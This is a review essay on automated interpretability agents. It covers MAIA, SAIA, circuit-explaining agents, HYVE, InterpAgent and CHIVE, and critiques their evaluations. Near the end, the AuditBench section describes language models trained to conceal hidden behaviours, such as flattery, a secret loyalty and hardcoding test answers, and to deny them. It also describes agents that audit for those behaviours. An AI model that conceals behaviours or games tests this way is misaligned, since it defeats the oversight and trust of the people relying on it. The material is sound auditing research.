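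A finding of no bias is even weaker evidence. The paper warns that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence", and the flagpole result shows why. The classifier might rely on the flag, and testing this requires an image of a flagpole without one. Stable Diffusion v1.5 often gets this kind of request wrong. If most of the supposedly bare poles had flags, the scores would look uniform even if the classifier depended on flags.

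### Stopping on a single image

Even when its tools work, MAIA can reach a wrong conclusion by stopping its experiments too early. In an example from the paper's appendix, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of its dataset exemplars did. It then gave a label specific to that image, without testing whether a more general one would fit. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. MAIA could have tested the label with a few more images, such as other underwater scenes and the same subject out of the water.

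The prompt's rule that only higher activations justify new hypotheses probably contributes to this. Once an image has produced the highest activation so far, most later results will be lower, and the rule gives GPT-4V a reason to ignore them. An image with a higher activation than every exemplar also passes the experiment log's activation check.

The same rule appears in the prompt for finding biases, where it makes even less sense. In that task, MAIA is looking for results such as a low score for a black labrador, but under the rule such a score would not justify a new hypothesis.

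The fresh GPT-4V instance that describes images is little help here, because the main instance still decides when the evidence is sufficient.

### SAIA's self-test

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA), which has to test its conclusion before it can stop. Three of the paper's seven authors, including Rott Shaham, had also worked on MAIA. SAIA's task is narrower than MAIA's. Given a vision model and a target concept such as "vase", it looks for other attributes that affect the model's score, such as flowers in the vase.

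Like MAIA, SAIA first forms hypotheses and tests them with experiments in a loop. It uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone model, and its prompt omits the rule about higher activations. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, it starts the self-test.

1. A separate language-model instance writes prompts for 10 images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and for 10 that should score low. All 20 contain the target concept, but only the first 10 have the attribute that SAIA identified.
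2. An image generator draws them, and the model under study scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns its conclusion.
4. Otherwise, SAIA receives the images and scores, along with 10 high-scoring real images, and starts another round of experiments.

The prompt for the new round attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the backbone more likely to abandon it. SAIA can use up to 10 rounds, though most runs end after two to four. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour.

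In one run, SAIA concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. In the self-test, pictures of children interacting directly with the bear scored highest, so SAIA investigated this interaction instead.

The low-scoring group is the main improvement over MAIA because it forces SAIA to look for counterexamples. Since every image contains the target, the group can also expose overly narrow conclusions that MAIA's predictive evaluation tends to miss. If SAIA wrongly concluded that a dog detector prefers corgis, the other dogs, which were expected to score low, would score as high as the corgis and disprove the conclusion.

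### Models with planted dependencies

To measure whether the self-test helps, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of known dependency. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird elsewhere, with a setting that controls how much lower. Other models depend on an object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of the person with it. Some have dependencies that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men.

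Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: a one-shot method in the style of MILAN, a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone, and the best result from 10 independent runs of the MAIA-style agent. Their main metric, the predictiveness score, is the share of correct predictions on 20 images, 10 that should score high according to a conclusion and 10 that should score low. SAIA's score generally rose with each round and finished above all three alternatives.

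That result partly reflects the choice of metric, which closely resembles SAIA's self-test. SAIA revises its conclusion until it passes one version of the test, and then Li and colleagues grade it on another. The third alternative is a fairer comparison because it picks the best of its 10 runs by predictiveness score. SAIA still beat it, so the gain doesn't come only from making more attempts and keeping the best.

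In a second measure, which does not reuse the self-test, GPT-4 saw the true description of each planted dependency and chose which of two answers matched it better. At the strong setting, it preferred SAIA's answer in 59 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. These rates are modest, but a forced choice can hide a larger advantage because ties are split about evenly. If two answers were equally good for 80% of the models and SAIA's was better for the other 20%, SAIA would win about 60% of the time. The rates were similar for all three alternatives, so they are little evidence that the MAIA-style agent did better than one-shot labelling on this benchmark.

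The clearest difference came from ten additional models, each with two planted cues. Five required both cues, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, while either cue was enough for the other five. Li and colleagues counted how many cues each agent identified.

| Cues needed | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
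| Either | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The self-test helps more when both cues are necessary. Suppose, for example, that a detector returns 0.9 when its condition holds and 0.1 when it doesn't. SAIA has concluded that the detector prefers wooden benches, and in each group of 10 test images, one bench happens to be on a beach.

| What the detector requires | Average, wooden benches | Average, other benches | Difference |
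|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden and on a beach | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Wooden or on a beach | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

In the first case, the groups barely differ, so SAIA has to keep looking and may discover the beach. In the second, the half-right conclusion separates the groups well enough to pass, so SAIA stops looking.

Li and colleagues likewise suggest that SAIA fails on either-cue models because it stops after finding one cue. But that can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither cue in the other three. They give a more convincing explanation in their appendix, where they say that SAIA sometimes settles on something that accompanies the true cues. For the bench detector, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often wooden. With only five models of each kind, the exact rates mean little, but the difference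 between four successes and none is substantial.

SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower on the models that ran against stereotype. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the backbone's own biases limit which hypotheses it proposes. The image generator has similar biases. It almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". Li and colleagues ran a test with a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, and varied how often the generator drew men when asked for a person. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when most of the people were men, presumably because there were few women to compare them with.

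SAIA often detected outright tool failures. Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with blank ones, so that the generator returned unrelated pictures. In 80% of the affected trials, SAIA detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. When the generator failed to follow a prompt, SAIA usually switched to another method, such as editing a real exemplar.

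### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models in which nobody had planted anything: a CLIP image encoder, scored by the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8, an object detector trained here for autonomous driving. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

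Li and colleagues selected real photographs with and without each attribute to check that the image generator had not caused these patterns. The table gives the average scores, starting with the photographs that have the attribute.

| Model and concept | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
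| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the expected sign on real photographs, but their sizes vary a lot. The difference for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, the one for wine glasses almost disappears, and the one for pedestrians doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. If the pedestrian difference reflects a real dependence on crosswalks, it matters for safety, because a car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere.

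The photographs alone cannot establish that dependence, because pedestrians on crosswalks may also be closer to the camera, larger in the frame or less hidden by parked cars, and any of these could raise the score. A better test would be to edit a crosswalk into and out of the same street scene, which SAIA already has the tool to do.

Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the model to decide whether a dependency is a fault. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher, since little else in a photograph would show it, but a crosswalk should make no difference to whether someone is a pedestrian.

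A full 10-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. At that price, a team could check the main classes of a detector before deploying it. If a reported dependency passed the self-test, the team would know that it predicts the model's scores on new generated images, but not whether SAIA had missed other dependencies.

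## Interpretability agents for language models, and how to tell whether they work

MAIA and SAIA change only the images that a vision model receives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes an agent for language models that can also change what happens inside the model, and examines how to tell whether the agent's explanations are right. Three of the paper's eight authors, including Rott Shaham, had worked on MAIA. The agent explains circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together carry out one task.

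### Attention heads and the indirect-object task

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. At each position, a head gives every token so far a weight and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to 1. The other components are MLPs, layers that process each position separately.

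The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to keep later heads from attending to "John". The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the end of the sentence as the prediction.

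### How the agent explains a circuit

A researcher supplies 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, so the agent doesn't have to find the circuit itself. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, then investigates one component at a time. It has three main tools:

- Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to from a given position.
- The logit lens converts a component's output into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. For an internal vector *h*, it computes softmax(*W* · LN(*h*)), where LN is the model's final normalisation step and *W* is the matrix that gives each possible token a score.
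- Activation patching takes a component's output from one prompt, inserts it while the model processes another, and measures how the prediction changes.

Patching is the kind of intervention that MAIA lacked.

In each round, Claude analyses the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses, and writes the next experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its prompt requires patching and includes a request for tests on new sentences. After Claude has described every component, a separate step groups the components by function, using only the descriptions and the evidence attached to them.

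The paper includes a run in which Claude studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers. In the first results, the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory was the giver. Claude hypothesised, among other things, that the head finds recipients or that it simply looks for names early in the sentence. Claude then changed "gave" to "talked" and "listened", reversed the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that the head promotes the person who has not yet acted, which is close to the published role. It also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

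### The agent against a one-shot system

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The smallest has 8 heads and completes acronyms, and the largest has 64 and tracks which object is in which box. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. Another score measured how closely the agent's groups of components matched the researchers' groups. Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

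In a one-shot system used for comparison, the same Claude model received a fixed set of results from all the tools and produced an explanation in a single pass. The agent did about as well as this system. Both were competitive with the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently.

The comparison tests whether Claude gained anything by choosing the experiments itself, and on these six tasks it apparently didn't. The one-shot system had experimental results too, so the comparison doesn't show that experiments are useless. Its fixed results included patching on ten prompts, whereas MILAN worked only from exemplars. The outcome is evidence against the claim that a model can design experiments well enough to improve on a first guess. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar mechanisms, because researchers had explained these circuits with much the same tools, so a standard set of results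 was likely to contain what Claude needed.

The score may also be too coarse to reveal an advantage. The circuit that predicts a year later than a given year has only two published groups, one entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of MLPs, so an explanation that reveals a component's type also reveals its group.

Haklay and colleagues reply that scoring final answers ignores the quality of the investigation. Their agent checked, for example, whether a head that handled people's names would also work for "the company and the client". The one-shot system could not run follow-up tests. A record of such tests helps anyone check a conclusion. But the case for agents was that experimenting would produce better explanations, and a better investigation doesn't support that case if the explanation is only equally good.

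### Doubtful answers and memorised ones

Published explanations are also an unreliable standard for grading an agent. Researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This makes the label a poor basis for marking the agent wrong, though it doesn't refute the label, because the head may behave differently on indirect-object sentences than on general text.

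The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its published analysis grouped 40 heads together as fetching the correct object. In a check on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 14.13 did so in 2% of them.

A more serious problem is that the backbone may already have memorised the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, without experiments or web access, it placed 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in their published groups. This was hard to notice during the investigations because Claude did not mention recognising the task, usually did not use the published terms, and still made mistakes.

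GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit. The agent's final description of head 9.9 includes the head's number, so if GPT-5 was given that text unchanged, it could have matched the description from memory.

Claude did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but from one example it guessed a sequence of steps much like the published one. Such good guesses could help explain why the two systems tied, since they leave less for experiments to add.

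To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them for the indirect-object task. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

The parameter α sets how much the results are shuffled, from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully shuffled). Both systems' scores changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply. Memory alone would have kept the scores high even at α = 1, so Claude must have relied on the evidence to some extent.

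The flat stretch up to α = 0.7 could reflect memory, or the pattern may still be recoverable from the data. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient in a 15-token sentence. At α = 0.7, shuffling creates a false peak of about 0.56 on a random token. But over many sentences the recipient still averages 0.29 and each other token about 0.05, so the pattern is easy to recover. At α = 0.9, the averages are 0.14 and 0.06, and with only ten sentences the false peaks can hide the difference.

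### Scoring the groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. Such a score could also guide an agent's work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents could reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, when public benchmarks measured their progress.

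The idea is that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (the key and query weights) and another that determines what it copies (the value and output weights). Haklay and colleagues swap each set between two heads in turn and measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

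dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√*J*ₖ + √*J*ₒ)

where *J*ₖ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and new probabilities after swapping the key and query weights, and *J*ₒ is the same quantity after swapping the value and output weights. The divergence is zero if the swap changes nothing.

They then give each head a silhouette score, (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The average score over all heads is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative when many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

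| Circuit | Random groups | Researchers' groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, but the agent again had no consistent advantage. Its lead on the GPT-2 circuit was about as large as the variation between runs (0.09 for the agent and 0.13 for the one-shot system). The agent did worse on box tracking, where the gap was clearest relative to the variation between runs (0.02 for both systems).

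The swap score is useful for choosing among several runs, at least on some circuits. On the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the researchers' groups (a rank correlation of 0.74), but on the Pythia version the correlation was only 0.03.

However, the score does not test the explanations themselves, so exchanging the descriptions of two groups would leave it unchanged. The score could also place two unrelated heads close together if neither has much effect on the output, because swapping them would change little. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

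### Circuits with known roles

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of memorised answers by testing agents on components whose roles are known by construction, like MAIA's synthetic neurons. The test uses 84 small language models, each trained to follow the steps of a known program, such as one that counts tokens or flags spam keywords. The programs determine the roles of 163 components across these models.

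Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, HYVE tries another, up to three. It then gives each component one of five role tags and describes the whole circuit's task. The researchers also ran a version that skipped the tests and kept the first hypothesis.

| Backbone | Correct role tags | Correct task descriptions | Task descriptions without tests | Code that ran |
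|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% |

The role tags are easier than they look, since always choosing the most common one would score 44%. Removing the tests lowered task accuracy by 10 points for Claude and 14 for Gemini, which is better evidence that experimenting helps than the comparison on published circuits. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen were only one to three tasks.

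A correct task description doesn't prove that the agent understood the circuit, because HYVE also sees five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. On a subset of 31 tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, matched HYVE's task accuracy with the same backbone. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 of those tasks, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

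When HYVE had a strong backbone model, its hypotheses usually fitted its observations, and more of the failures came during testing. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker. The agent in *FIND* similarly designed a good experiment and then misread the result.

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini explained only one, although it had written the best task descriptions on the small models. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking. Gemini often treated a component whose output merely correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer, an error that interventions are supposed to prevent.

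### Finding something to explain

HYVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues both need someone to select the components first. InterpAgent, the system in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), searches for them itself. It takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", runs several groups of prompts through the model, and uses statistical tests to pick out the sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on one group than on the others. The search is deliberately broad. For Romance languages it returned 2,453 candidates, and a language model kept 18 of them. The method also works on neurons. In a model trained on Python code, it found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand as handling quotation marks.

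A second agent explains the chosen feature. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, measures the activations and revises the label, for up to four rounds. In one case, the one-shot label for a feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. When the agent revised the label, it added that the text was informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that this refinement consistently improves on one-shot labels. They ranked all the labels for each feature on seven measures, and a refined label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each one-shot label was ranked against as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what chance would produce, and the GPT-4o mini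 result is worse. A fairer test would compare the one-shot label with only the final refined one.

### Investigating a whole model

Other agents look for hidden behaviours in a model as a whole. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue.

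Tools that read or changed the models' internal activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce useful evidence that the agent then fails to use. For example, one model secretly hardcoded answers to programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. An agent built on a stronger model than Haiku might have used this evidence.

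*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by what they predict, much as MAIA's predictive evaluation did. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, such as a coding error, and an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. If misleading parameter names caused the error, for instance, renaming them should make it rarer. Predictions can be checked against these measured outcomes without relying on expert opinion or published explanations.

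Karvonen and colleagues then asked other agents to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and its suspected cause, but their output almost never linked the two, so the agents had to infer the connection. Making the edit shows directly whether the behaviour changes, but this only works for causes in the prompt.
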